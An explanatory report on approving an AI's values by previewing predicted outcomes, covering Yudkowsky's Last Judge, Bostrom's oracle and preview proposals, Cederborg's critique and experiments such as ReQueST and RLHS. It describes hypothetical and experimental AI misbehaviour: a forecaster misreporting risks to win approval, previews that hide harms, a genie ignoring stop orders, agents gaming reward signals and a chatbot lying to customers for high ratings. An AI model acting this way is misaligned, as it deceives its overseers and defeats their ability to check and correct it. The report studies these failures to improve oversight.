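# Approving an AI's values by previewing their predicted outcomes

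## What it means to approve values by previewing their consequences

Some proposals for giving a powerful AI system its values include a stage at which people look at a prediction of what those values would bring about. If they reject it, the values do not take effect. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer with a single yes or no. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a related feature, which he called preview functionality, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Superintelligence 15*, notes for a reading group on the book, Katja Grace summarizes this feature as the AI describing what it will do before doing it.

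In this report, candidate values are a set of values, goals or rules proposed for an AI but not yet in force. The preview is what people see of the world predicted to result if the AI adopted them. The judge is the person or group that sees the preview and approves or rejects the candidate values. Ratification is the human approval that candidate values need before they can take effect. The forecaster is the AI system that predicts the consequences. It may be the same system that proposed the values or a separate one, such as an "oracle", Bostrom's word for an AI that only answers questions.

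The forecaster produces a conditional forecast, a prediction of what happens if someone makes a given choice. Unlike an ordinary forecast such as "It will rain tomorrow," the conditional forecast "If you take the coast road, you will be late" can't be checked if the driver takes the other road.

### Why leave the values for an AI to work out

Yudkowsky's main objection to giving an AI a written list of values is that any list leaves things out. He writes that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that even if ten written principles carried ten of them into a machine intact, the machine would disregard the rest. It might sacrifice people's liberty to keep them from harm, because liberty wasn't on the list. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopaedia-style account of his proposal, cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth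 having for their own sake. That list has more than 25 entries and is still incomplete.

Values are also hard to put into words, because a moral principle that sounds clear to a person depends on much that the person already feels and knows, and a machine may share none of it. Yudkowsky's example is an AI trained to make humans smile, which might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, where the AI satisfies the words of a goal in a way that the people who set it would hate. Haggstrom (2014), writing about Bostrom's book, reports that an explicit collection of values safe from perverse instantiation seems hard or impossible to produce, and that Bostrom therefore concentrates on indirect methods, in which the AI helps find the values.

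According to the "value is fragile" thesis, a nearly correct written list of values is likely to be almost worthless, like a telephone number with one wrong digit. *Superintelligence 14*, from the same reading group, makes this comparison and notes that the thesis is controversial. If it is false, a carefully written list might be good enough.

Even a complete and exact list would lock in the opinions of the people who wrote it. In an example from Arbital's article, the ancient Greeks program such a machine and ask it for glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky points out that American buses were racially segregated within living memory, and he expects later generations to see some practice that now seems harmless much as we see slavery.

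Yudkowsky proposes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI acts on what humanity would agree in wanting if it knew more and thought longer. He starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. CEV applies the same step to everyone alive, and to much harder questions. The AI models people's minds and estimates what they would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Where these extended wishes agree, the AI acts on them, and where they diverge or cannot be predicted, it leaves the options open. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of wishes as well as the number of people who hold them. In Yudkowsky's sketch, a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people could offset a faint, muddled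 one held by 60%, and it takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He offers CEV only as a starting procedure, which people might well want to replace if their wishes were extended in this way. Arbital's article recommends CEV for a project's second advanced AI, on the grounds that nobody is likely to get something so complicated right the first time.

Anyone can read a written list of values, but with CEV the programmers would not know what the AI would pursue until it had done the extrapolation. Yudkowsky himself asks what happens if the procedure works as designed and harms people anyway. He then raises the idea of looking at the outcome first.

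### Three things a person can approve

"Approving an AI's values" can mean different things, depending on what information the judge has. Suppose a government plans to let an AI allocate the country's medical care, deciding which hospitals get money, which drugs the state buys and who goes first on a waiting list. Before the AI starts, a panel of doctors and ordinary citizens must approve its values.

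The panel might receive a statement of values such as "gain as many years of healthy life as possible for the money available, and count every year the same, whoever lives it." This statement is short and public, and people can argue about it. But the panel approves the statement as it understands it. An AI could interpret the same words in a way nobody on the panel had considered, as a reason to stop treating heart attacks in old people, who have few healthy years left to gain, and to spend the money on the knees and eyesight of the middle-aged.

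Or the panel might receive a procedure for deriving values, for example a small CEV, which would work out what the country's residents would want from their health service if they had all the facts and years to discuss them, and do whatever they would broadly agree on. The attraction is that people who disagree about the answer can still agree on how to find it. Arbital's article illustrates this with two physicists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other's figure go into an AI, and a number halfway between would satisfy neither, but both could agree to an AI that weighs the evidence by the rules of probability. In the same way, a panel member who would put children first and another who would put the sickest first might both accept the procedure. The article concedes that this is easier while the AI has not yet produced an answer,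 or does not reveal it.

The panel would be approving a description of a procedure, and even if that description were excellent, the program might do something else. Yudkowsky observes that one could call a process "volition-extrapolating" even if it models Fred being replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the plant's leaves.

The remaining possibility is to show the panel a forecast of what would happen with the AI in charge and acting on these values, for example to the country's hospitals, patients and death rates over the next ten years. A forecast can expose mistakes from any source. Bad drafting, a programming error and a principle that sounded better than it works would all show up as patients going without care, and the panel could refuse without finding the cause. Its members also would not need a shared moral theory, since the two who disagree about children and the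 sickest can both object to untreated heart attacks, each for their own reasons.

People find it much easier to recoil from a bad society than to describe a good one in full, and a forecast also lets them use that ability. Yudkowsky appeals to it when he defends CEV against critics who worry that humanity might turn out to want horrible things. He replies that a critic who pictures the horrible thing and says "Yuck" is using exactly the capacity that the extrapolation is supposed to draw on.

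Previewing outcomes can undermine the agreement that made the procedure attractive. People who accepted a fair procedure without knowing its result may withdraw once they see who benefits. In *Superintelligence 25*, Grace reports that Bostrom sees this as a drawback of having an oracle describe what another AI is going to do, because the project's sponsors may become less willing to let that AI carry out its mandate. Grace thinks that someone who sees a substantial chance of an AI destroying the world would not give up an effective check on it just to keep the sponsors content. This seems right if the check is effective, but she has doubts about that too. She argues that if human values are so intricate that the AI has failed to learn them, it is unlikely to be able to identify the parts of the future that people would object to.

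The forecast is only evidence. Approval puts the candidate values into effect, and they stay in force even if the country turns out differently from the preview.

### From candidate values to a verdict

Between the proposal and the decision there are several steps, and different people or systems may be in charge of each.

1. Someone puts forward candidate values. In the medical case this is the sentence about years of healthy life. A ministry might have written it, or an AI might have derived it.
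2. The forecaster makes a conditional forecast of what will happen if the AI adopts these values. For comparison it also needs a forecast of what will happen if the panel refuses and the present system carries on.
3. Someone selects what to show. The full forecast covers millions of patients over ten years, far more than a panel can read.
4. Someone turns the selection into a form that people can take in, such as a table, a written account, a film or a tour of a simulated hospital.
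5. The panel gives its verdict.
6. The AI adopts the values, or it does not. After a rejection the present system may simply continue, or the ministry may come back with new candidates and begin again.

The forecast will rarely describe a single future, because a sensible forecaster assigns probabilities to several. If the forecaster is well calibrated, its probabilities match how often things happen, so about five of every hundred events it gives a 5% chance will occur. Yudkowsky expects CEV itself to give answers of this kind. For example, an approximate extrapolation might give 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposition.

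For the medical AI, suppose that the forecast looks like this (the figures are invented):

| If the AI adopts the values | Probability | Preventable deaths over ten years, compared with the present system |
|---|---|---|
| Money moves to neglected treatments and waiting lists shrink | 70% | 20,000 fewer |
| Little changes | 25% | no difference |
| The AI closes most rural hospitals, whose patients are mainly old, and spends the money elsewhere | 5% | 60,000 more |

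The expected value of an uncertain choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Here 70% of 20,000 is 14,000 deaths avoided, and 5% of 60,000 is 3,000 deaths added, so the expected result is 11,000 fewer deaths. None of the three futures has that result. It is roughly the average a country would get if it could make the same choice many times, but this country will choose only once. One panel member may vote yes because of the average, while another accepts every number in the table but votes no because she won't risk a one-in-twenty chance of abandoning the countryside. A better forecast would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about values.

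### Five faults in the medical example

Suppose the panel votes yes, and ten years later the rural hospitals have closed. The preview may still have been sound, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. But the yes vote could also have resulted from a fault in the process, of which there are at least five different kinds.

The forecast may have been wrong, perhaps because the forecaster relied on an old census and underestimated how quickly the countryside was ageing. Older patients have fewer healthy years to gain, so the AI had a stronger reason to close their hospitals than the forecaster assumed. A forecaster with better data would have put the chance of closures at 30% and the chance of the good outcome at 45%. With those numbers the expected result is 9,000 more deaths, so the average no longer supports a yes.

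The forecaster may instead have been dishonest, calculating 30% but reporting 5%, possibly because its training had rewarded it whenever a panel said yes. The panel would see the same table as in the case of the old census. But while better data would help a forecaster that made an honest mistake, it wouldn't make a dishonest one report what it had found.

Even when a forecast is accurate and honest, the panel may see an unrepresentative sample of it. Suppose the panel sees ten simulated futures instead of the table, and all ten come from the 70% in which things go well. Or the ten are a fair draw but show only city hospitals. Either can happen without anyone intending it. In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace points out that an AI describing a large and complicated future must leave out nearly everything, so it has to direct the judge's attention to the details that matter. It can do this if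 it knows that rural closures might upset people but is unsure how much. If it is wrong about what people care about and doesn't know where it is wrong, it has no reason to mention the closures.

The way outcomes are described can also mislead the panel. Even if the sample is fair and includes the closures, the account may spend two lines on "the concentration of specialist care in regional centres" and three pages on a girl whose tumour a new scanner caught in time. Every statement in it would be true. An account that followed a farmer dying in an ambulance two hours from the nearest hospital would leave a very different impression of the same forecast, but it could also mislead by making a 5% risk feel like the most likely result.

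Finally, the candidates may have been selected for their appeal to the panel. For example, the ministry might have an AI generate ten thousand sets of candidate values, predict how the panel would react to the preview of each, and submit only the one with the best predicted reaction. Even if the preview that the panel sees were accurate, honest, fairly sampled and plainly told, the search would still favour values whose harms fall where the panel is not looking. If previews stop at ten years, a set of values that gives no weight to training new doctors has an advantage, because the money saved goes to patients inside the preview and the shortage of doctors begins in year fifteen. In the extreme case, the search finds what the researcher Stuart Armstrong calls a siren world, a possible future that passes inspection while hiding something terrible. Even a much smaller search can cause trouble.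 Arbital's article advises against taking a dozen tries at defining CEV, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

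## The Last Judge's single yes or no

In Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, the check on CEV comes after the programmers have built the AI but before they let it act on the world. Yudkowsky considers letting the programmers "peek" at the predicted outcome themselves, or having them appoint a Last Judge, someone known for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at it for them. The judge returns one bit, a 1 or a 0, and the AI goes ahead only if it is a 1.

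Yudkowsky gives an example of an outcome the Last Judge might need to stop. Suppose only 20% of people care about fairness, even after the AI has worked out what everyone would want with more knowledge and time. The other 80% might then agree that anyone who owns computing power can do anything with it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. They lose nothing under this rule, so it is adopted. Yudkowsky thinks CEV could produce something like this, but he won't add a bill of rights to prevent it, because he expects he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. When a correspondent says this makes him uncomfortable, Yudkowsky answers that CEV could in theory do arbitrarily awful things, but the Last Judge has to say yes first.

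He does not commit to having a judge, however. His general safety rule is to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. Before launching CEV, the programmers would therefore have to verify that the AI is significantly better than they are at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. He tentatively thinks a finished theory of safe AI would specify how to verify this and whether the verification requires a Last Judge. The rule can also count against having a judge, because if the AI really is the better checker, a person who overrules it replaces a better judgement with a worse one. But the programmers' evidence that the AI is better comes from tests they designed, and looking at the outcome might reveal something those tests missed.

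### Why the judge may stop the AI but not steer it

Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Programmers can always decline to take part in something, so they can shut the AI down, vote on shutting it down, or leave that decision to a Last Judge. But he regards adjusting a running CEV as a way of taking over the world, because the outcome would then reflect what the programmers want. He sees them as ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and a judge they appoint doesn't deserve one either.

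Yudkowsky tests the limit of a single yes or no with a thought experiment. He asks what advice you would give al-Qaeda programmers who are about to create a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. You would not want them to discover that humanity ends up atheist and then "correct" the result. Yudkowsky says he would advise them to surround any Last Judge with safeguards against such meddling, and that he follows the same advice himself. A judge who could amend the outcome would be safe only if the judge's values were good, so people with very different values have less to fear from each other when the judge can only refuse.

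The judge may also be wrong about what is good. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might rejoice that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and might doubt that abolition was a good idea if it led there. He says that something about humanity's far future is guaranteed to horrify us, however good it is. If he is right, a judge who rejects every horrifying future will reject all of them, so the judge has to distinguish catastrophes from good futures that are shocking because they are unfamiliar.

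Some cases would be hard even for a broad-minded judge. Yudkowsky asks what should happen to infants if an AI follows each individual's extended wishes. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so the AI might help infants develop into something else. He invites the reader to volunteer as Last Judge, look at the weeping parents, read the philosophical justifications and decide whether to shut the AI down. He doesn't expect this outcome, but he says if he wrote down ten such questions, he would get some of the answers wrong.

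Yudkowsky expects other people to build careless AIs that could kill everyone, so a mistaken no from the Last Judge would use up time that humanity may not have. He also says that one can say no at any point before the final launch and humanity will be no worse off than before, but this is true only if the world stays as it was.

### How many tries turn a veto into control

If the Last Judge says no, the programmers might try another procedure. Yudkowsky suggests starting from an idealized generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism, or from an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. He would allow at least three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, but says the programmers should be extremely reluctant to try sixteen. He calls it gerrymandering to flip through acceptable solutions looking for one that suits them especially well.

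A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of four equally likely options takes two bits, and picking one of eight takes three. In general, picking one of k takes log2(k) bits, the power to which 2 must be raised to give k. Picking one of three tries takes about 1.58 bits, which Yudkowsky rounds to 1.6, and picking one of sixteen takes 4.

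The formula log2(k) measures only the choice of which candidate takes effect, so it gives zero for a single try, even though the judge still returns one bit. A judge with one candidate decides whether the AI runs, but not what it does if it runs. If refusing every candidate counts as one more possible result, k tries have k + 1 results, and the judge's total influence is at most log2(k + 1) bits.

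| Tries allowed | Bits for choosing among the candidates | Bits if the judge can also refuse them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10 |

The panel choosing values for a medical AI shows how these bits become control. Suppose the policy depends on four yes-or-no questions: whether to keep rural hospitals open, whether to put children first, whether to pay for very expensive drugs, and whether to let patients pay to skip the queue. There are sixteen combinations of answers. If the ministry offers one combination and the panel can only accept or reject it, the ministry has set the policy. If the ministry is prepared to offer all sixteen in turn, the panel can keep refusing until its favourite comes up. By saying only no and yes, the panel then settles all four questions as fully as if it had written the policy itself. Each time the number of tries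 doubles, the panel can settle one more question.

The calculation assumes that the panel gives no reasons. The process stops at the first yes, so until then the ministry learns only how many times the panel has said no. If the panel could also name which of eight parts of the plan it disliked most, each refusal could carry three more bits of information, and a few rounds would be enough to negotiate the whole policy.

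Counting the judge's bits also leaves out the influence of the people who chose the first candidate. If they picked it from a thousand possible procedures, they made a choice of about ten bits before the judge saw anything. Bits don't measure the stakes either, since a choice between extinction and a good future is still only one bit.

The judge's temperament matters more when the number of tries is limited. Suppose (with invented figures) that 10 of every 100 candidates would turn out terribly and 90 would turn out well. A nervous judge rejects all 10 terrible ones, but also 45 good ones that look alarming. This judge never approves a catastrophe, but will reject three candidates in a row about one time in six, if the candidates are independent. A more tolerant judge rejects 8 of the terrible ones and only 9 of the good ones. The chance of three rejections in a row falls to about one in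 200, but 2 of the 83 approved candidates are terrible. Yudkowsky's preference for a broad-minded judge therefore increases the risk of approving a terrible candidate. In practice the candidates would not be independent, because the same team would produce all of them and could repeat its mistakes. Yudkowsky says that if the first try fails, the programmers have demanded too little of themselves and should rethink their whole strategy before trying again.

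He does allow the AI a small search before the judge looks. If humanity's extended wishes don't agree at first, the AI may extend them further or do the steps in a second order before giving up. It must search only for agreement, accept the first result that is good enough, and never force people's wishes to agree. A Last Judge then checks that the answer makes sense. Searching very many candidates for the one most likely to please the judge would break these conditions.

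### Bostrom's oracle and previews

In *Re: Passive AI* (2005), a mailing list message, Bostrom suggested that a group could first build an oracle and ask it about the likely results of different plans, before gambling on an AI that might transform the world. He thought an oracle's goal might be easier to specify than CEV. For example, the goal could be to find the most accurate answer it can in five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. He was replying to Michael Wilson, who had warned that an oracle asked for a plan would reshape the world through whoever carried it out, and that some fool would soon ask one how to build an AI to serve his own goals. Bostrom agreed that people who could question an oracle would be very powerful and that access would have to be limited, but he pointed out that any other kind of advanced AI could also end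 up in the wrong hands.

Bostrom added that one could use the oracle without taking the Last Judge's position. People worried about that position could ask the oracle for advice on the problem, or simply ask for a drug to cure cancer. He did not explain in the message how someone could ask about the consequences of a world-changing AI, act on the answer and still avoid being its judge. His suggestion avoids the single fateful verdict, but without further rules it lets the people asking the questions steer the design. A person who asks a hundred questions and revises the design after each answer has far more influence than the Last Judge, who gives only one yes or no.

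In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom returns to previews when he compares two kinds of AI. A genie carries out one command and waits for the next, while a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad goals. A genie's owner can order it to stop, but Bostrom argues that this makes it little safer, because the genie will ignore the order if carrying out its present command has become its final goal. Since a working check has to come before the action, he describes a "genie-with-a-preview," which predicts the important results of a command and asks for confirmation before carrying it out. A sovereign could have the same feature, but it may need approval only once, whereas a genie's owner can approve or refuse every command and so steer it in detail over many commands.

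Later in the book, Bostrom lists ratification among the main design choices for a superintelligence, along with its goals and how it makes decisions and forms beliefs. In his example, a project plans to launch a sovereign meant to carry out CEV, but first builds an oracle only to answer questions about what the sovereign would do. If the oracle predicts a ruined future, the project can scrap the code and try something else. The oracle might not predict the details, but Bostrom thinks its forecast would probably be better than ours. If even a superintelligence could predict nothing about the code, he thinks we would be crazy to run it.

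He also sees a danger in giving the reviewer too much choice. People may have reason to want a future with some surprises and room to grow in unplanned directions, and a reviewer who could send back every draft that did not match present tastes might remove both. On balance he recommends using a preview if one is available, but with a simple veto that the reviewer can use only a few times before the whole project ends. A veto suits his purpose because he wants ratification mainly to prevent catastrophic mistakes, and he hopes that a superintelligence with sound foundations would correct the smaller ones itself.

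If the project must end after a few refusals, the judge is under more pressure to approve the last candidate. Refusing it means the project will produce no AI, whereas a judge who refuses the first candidate can expect another. A judge who fears a worse AI from somewhere else may therefore approve an outcome on the last try that they would have rejected earlier, which makes that approval weaker evidence that the outcome is good. Yudkowsky does not want the limit to be absolute. He says it might be better to continue and accept accusations of gerrymandering than to give up and let humanity perish.

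### When the sponsors see the result

Bostrom also worries that ratification could make people who see the result less willing to defer to the AI. CEV could keep the peace between opposing factions as long as each expects the AI to prove it right, but a preview would end that expectation. If the project had instead told its AI to do whatever is morally best, the sponsors might abandon the plan when they saw the sacrifices it required.

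Grace considers this drawback tiny compared with the risk of an AI destroying the world. She also suggests replacing some of the sponsors' lost ignorance with deliberate randomness. For the medical AI, this could mean showing the panel that one region gains three hospitals and another loses two, then drawing lots after the vote to decide which is which.

Grace's comparison is convincing if the sponsors do nothing worse than quarrel over their shares. But a faction that sees itself losing might leave and rush to launch its own AI, and then the preview would have increased the risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky takes this kind of danger seriously enough that one of CEV's aims is to give people no motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions.

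The Last Judge avoids part of this problem, because one person sees the predicted outcome and everyone else learns only yes or no. The factions still don't know who wins, so they can each hope that the AI will agree with them. This works only if the judge keeps the secret and the factions agree on a judge without knowing what that person will see.

A single verdict also makes the workload manageable. Grace notes that substantial human oversight looks unhelpful in a world of trillions of AIs, each faster and smarter than a person, but that it might be reasonable for a brief period in which one team watches over one AI before it takes control. In *Superintelligence 15* she adds that an AI could become very slow if a person had to fully understand every internal decision it made. The Last Judge has to understand only one outcome, although that outcome may be the whole future of humanity.

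### A judge produced by extrapolation

If people today would recoil from a good future, one remedy is to base the veto on what an AI predicts a person would think with more knowledge and more time. CEV makes this kind of prediction for everyone. Yudkowsky later looked favourably on a related idea, a single veto based on the wishes his institute's donors would have under those conditions, combined and weighted by the share of their income they had given. He noted that CEV would then also need to be changed so that it did not aim for an outcome that only just escaped the veto.

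In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg argues that this kind of judge, which acts as an off switch, does not make it less urgent to work out which values an AI should have, because no version of the switch reliably stops an AI with terrible values. He does not object to adding one.

Some of the failures he describes are practical. The switch may not work. Reckless people may remove it because they are certain that their values are correct. After it has stopped the launch several times, perhaps correctly each time, sensible people may decide it is faulty and disable it because they fear that a rival is about to launch something worse.

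Cederborg's main example concerns a switch that works exactly as its builders intended. They want to extend the mind of a man called Steve, but because of a mistaken assumption about what a human mind is, their procedure extends something that depends on the details of Steve's neurons but isn't Steve. The resulting mind, which was supposed to represent him, is very intelligent and understands what has happened. Because it knows it did not start out as a human, it is deeply uncomfortable about blocking anything that humans have begun. It dislikes the values it has to judge, but its discomfort about interfering is stronger, so it approves them. Steve doesn't object either, because he never understood what was wrong with the values or the procedure. The AI has no reason to object, since these same definitions determine its goal. In Cederborg's worst case, the AI goes on to hurt Steve as much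 as it can.

The story depends on this mind having one very particular scruple, and Cederborg does not estimate how likely that is. The point about shared assumptions applies even without that scruple. If the same mistake affects both the values and the judge, the judge may be least reliable when the values are worst.

He says this could also happen if designers require the extended mind to approve of the procedure that produced it. A mind called "Dave" would pass this test because he approves of any procedure that produces Dave. The test therefore favours minds like his, even if Steve would have detested them. It can also remove good judges. Suppose the procedures for producing the judge and the values contain the same hidden flaw. A mind that understood the flaw would reject the values, but it would also disapprove of its own origin and fail the test. The minds that remain are more likely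 to be those that don't see the flaw. The designers can't solve this by extending the mind until it sees everything, because there is no objectively correct distance to extend it, and a mind that understands more may reach conclusions that the original person finds incomprehensible.

A judge is less useful when it shares the team's mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that the values contain a terrible flaw, and the judge misses one flaw in ten. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the flaw, the chance of launching flawed values is 1%. But if half of all flaws come from an assumption the judge shares, and it misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, the chance rises to 5.5%. This is still better than the 10% chance without a judge. But if the team relies on the judge and becomes careless, so that the chance of a flaw rises to 30%, the chance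 of launching flawed values is 16.5%, which is higher than the 10% chance with the team's original care and no judge.

Cederborg compares this with a driver who would be better off without a seatbelt because he thinks it gives complete protection. He also points out that brakes can prevent a crash and let the driver reach somewhere more dangerous than the crash. Similarly, a veto that catches programming errors could help a team launch an AI that works properly but has terrible values. He thinks the veto may well benefit an ordinary person if the AI's values give that person a real say over the parts of those values that concern them. Otherwise, he finds it hard to see how the veto could be worth having for them.

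### Which objections apply to a living judge

Yudkowsky's Last Judge was an actual person, so nobody has to extend a mind to create the judge. This avoids the mistaken copy of Steve, the preference for minds like Dave, and the question of how far to extend a mind. The practical failures remain, as do the dangers of overconfidence and of a veto that removes programming errors but leaves bad values in place.

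A living judge who grew up in the same society as the programmers may also share their assumptions, and so fail to notice a practice that later generations would regard as a crime. But an ordinary person does not need to understand the theory of extrapolation to object to a terrible result. Cederborg says that Steve would not use a veto even if he had one, because he does not understand why the values are bad. This is plausible if Steve sees only a description of the values, but if an accurate preview shows the AI tormenting him, he will surely say no.

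The one-bit limit makes the team more likely to overrule the judge. After a living judge has refused three times, the team will want to know whether the judge has seen a catastrophe or is merely shocked by an unfamiliar way of life. But an explanation would give them the guidance that the limit is meant to withhold. Without an explanation, a team that fears a rival's launch has less reason to respect the third no.

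## How previews are made and how accurate they are

Making a preview requires a model of what the AI will do, a model of how the world will respond, and a way to present their combined forecast so that the person judging the AI's values can understand it. Errors in either model carry over into the preview, and the form of the preview determines how much of the forecast it conveys.

### Three forms of preview

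The panel judging the medical AI could explore a simulated country, read or watch a scenario, or study a table of statistics.

| Form | What the forecaster must supply | What the form drops |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation to explore | A working model of places, institutions and people, ready for anything a visitor asks | Most other possible futures, and whatever the visitor doesn't look at |
| Written or filmed scenario | One chain of events, with characters and a point of view | Everything off the chosen path, and usually the probabilities |
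| Summary statistics | Probabilities for quantities that someone chose in advance | Anything nobody thought to count, and what life is like for the people counted |

In a simulation, a panel member could walk into a village hospital in year seven, find the maternity ward locked and ask a nurse why. Because the panel member chooses where to look, she might discover a harm that nobody had listed. But the program has to fill in everything she sees or asks about, including details the forecast doesn't cover. If the forecaster has no idea how nurses' hours will change, the simulated nurse still has to look either tired or rested. The panel member can't tell which details are based on evidence and which the program made up.

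The writer of a scenario only has to decide what happens in the story, but each added detail makes the exact story less likely. If a scenario has twenty independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 12% (0.9^20). The scenario can still be useful if its details represent something more general. If a farmer in the story dies in an ambulance, for example, the panel needs to know whether many people like him will die that way, even if the story is wrong about that particular farmer.

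Statistics can be accurate even if the forecaster can't predict any individual's life, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. A table can also list several possible futures and their probabilities. But a table of preventable deaths would not show that hospitals had stopped asking patients for consent.

The ministry could combine these forms by letting the panel pick a row of the table and then explore a simulated future from that row. The panel would know how likely its future was, although the details would be no more accurate than the model that produced them.

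### Rating behaviour before it happens

Researchers have tried the idea on a much smaller scale. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method in which a user rates imagined behaviour before a computer agent acts on those ratings. The program first trains a simulator on recordings of an agent moving about at random. It then uses the simulator to generate short imagined sequences, and the user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these labels. When the user is satisfied with the reward model, the agent starts to act for real, choosing the actions that the two models predict will earn the most reward.

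The final decision to stop rating and let the agent act resembles ratification. But the user has much more influence than the Last Judge, because every label changes the agent's goal.

ReQueST deliberately looks for informative sequences. It composes some that the reward model is unsure about, some that it rates very highly, some that it rates very badly, and some that differ from everything the user has already labelled. The highly rated ones can expose mistakes, because the user may hate what the reward model likes. To balance usefulness against realism, the program chooses the sequence τ that maximizes

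J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) measures how well the sequence τ meets one of these four aims, p(τ) is how likely the sequence is under the simulator, and λ is the weight given to realism. If λ is zero, the program can show the user sequences that are impossible under the simulator.

Reddy and colleagues designed one test so that realistic sequences would miss a danger. An agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap, and it started far from the trap during training but close to it in the final test. Agents trained on ratings of real behaviour had not gone near the trap, so they never learned about it and failed 75% of the time. ReQueST generated hypothetical positions inside the trap, its reward model learned to recognise all the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. In a car-racing game, where the final test resembled the training, ReQueST did best when it showed only sequences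 that were possible according to the simulator.

In these tests, a program with access to the right answers acted as the judge in place of a human user. The method also wasn't entirely safe, since an agent exploring at random to gather data for the simulator can run into real danger.

About two years later, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used people for both steps. The agent's task was to eat three apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total steering a figure around the arena, and a simulator learned from their recordings to predict what the figure would see next. Contractors then spent ten hours watching 700 short clips generated by the simulator and drawing a curve over each one to show how good or bad every moment was.

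The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls than an agent that learned by ordinary trial and error. The ordinary agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. The only falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings of those falls and repeated the whole process, the new agent was about as safe as the first.

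A simulator can therefore help people prevent a disaster that was absent from its training data, as long as it shows the events leading up to the disaster and people recognise the danger. The contractors gave low marks for getting close to the edge, which was enough to keep the agent away from it. Some disasters have no visible lead-up. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the robot lets go.

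In another version of the task, the reward signal depended on the distance between two blocks in the arena. The ordinary agent mostly ignored the apples and pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high. ReQueST's agent relied on the contractors' ratings instead and ate apples. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognise, in which case rating imagined behaviour would not help.

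The ratings did not fully describe the task either. The contractors were told to rate each moment by the distance to the nearest apple, so an agent that followed their ratings perfectly would have walked up to an apple and stayed there. The researchers had to add a bonus for eating it. Similarly, a panel could approve of every scene in a preview without saying what the health service is for.

Errors in ReQueST's simulator also had little time to build up, because the agent planned 100 steps ahead, carried out 50, checked where it was and planned again. Ratification lacks this advantage. A panel approving ten years of health policy, for example, votes before it can observe any of the results.

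### Rating the consequences instead of the advice

Developers often train chatbots by having people rate their answers and rewarding the kinds that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A customer who rates advice as soon as she hears it has to guess how well it will turn out, and the advice itself influences her guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated what the customer did next and what resulted, and only then asked for the rating.

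In the main test, a chatbot advised customers on which of three products to buy. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price the customer paid, so the best possible score was 1.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely tells her that the cheapest one has it. Buying it scores 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If she is 90% sure that it does, she expects a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a simulator estimates only a 10% chance, the expected score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Telling her truthfully to buy nothing would score 0 in both cases. With these invented probabilities, the lie scores higher than the truthful advice when she rates it immediately, but lower when the rating is based on the simulation.

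Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even with an inaccurate simulator. The simulator's prediction doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort it. They are right about the incentive, but the simulator's errors can still reward a lie. If it wrongly gives the television a 60% chance of having 8K, the lie scores 0.2 and the truth still scores 0. Training could then teach the chatbot to steer customers towards whatever the simulator overrates.

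In the experiments, chatbots trained on immediate ratings satisfied customers more and more, while the real value of the customers' purchases fell below zero. When the ratings were based on simulated consequences, satisfaction and value both rose. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two kinds of chatbot in imaginary shopping tasks.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated consequences |
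|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned the consequences, and then they strongly preferred the one that had served them better. This supports the basic idea of a preview, that people judge better when they see results. But the consequence here was one simple fact about a product, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer processes with many stages may need more elaborate simulations.

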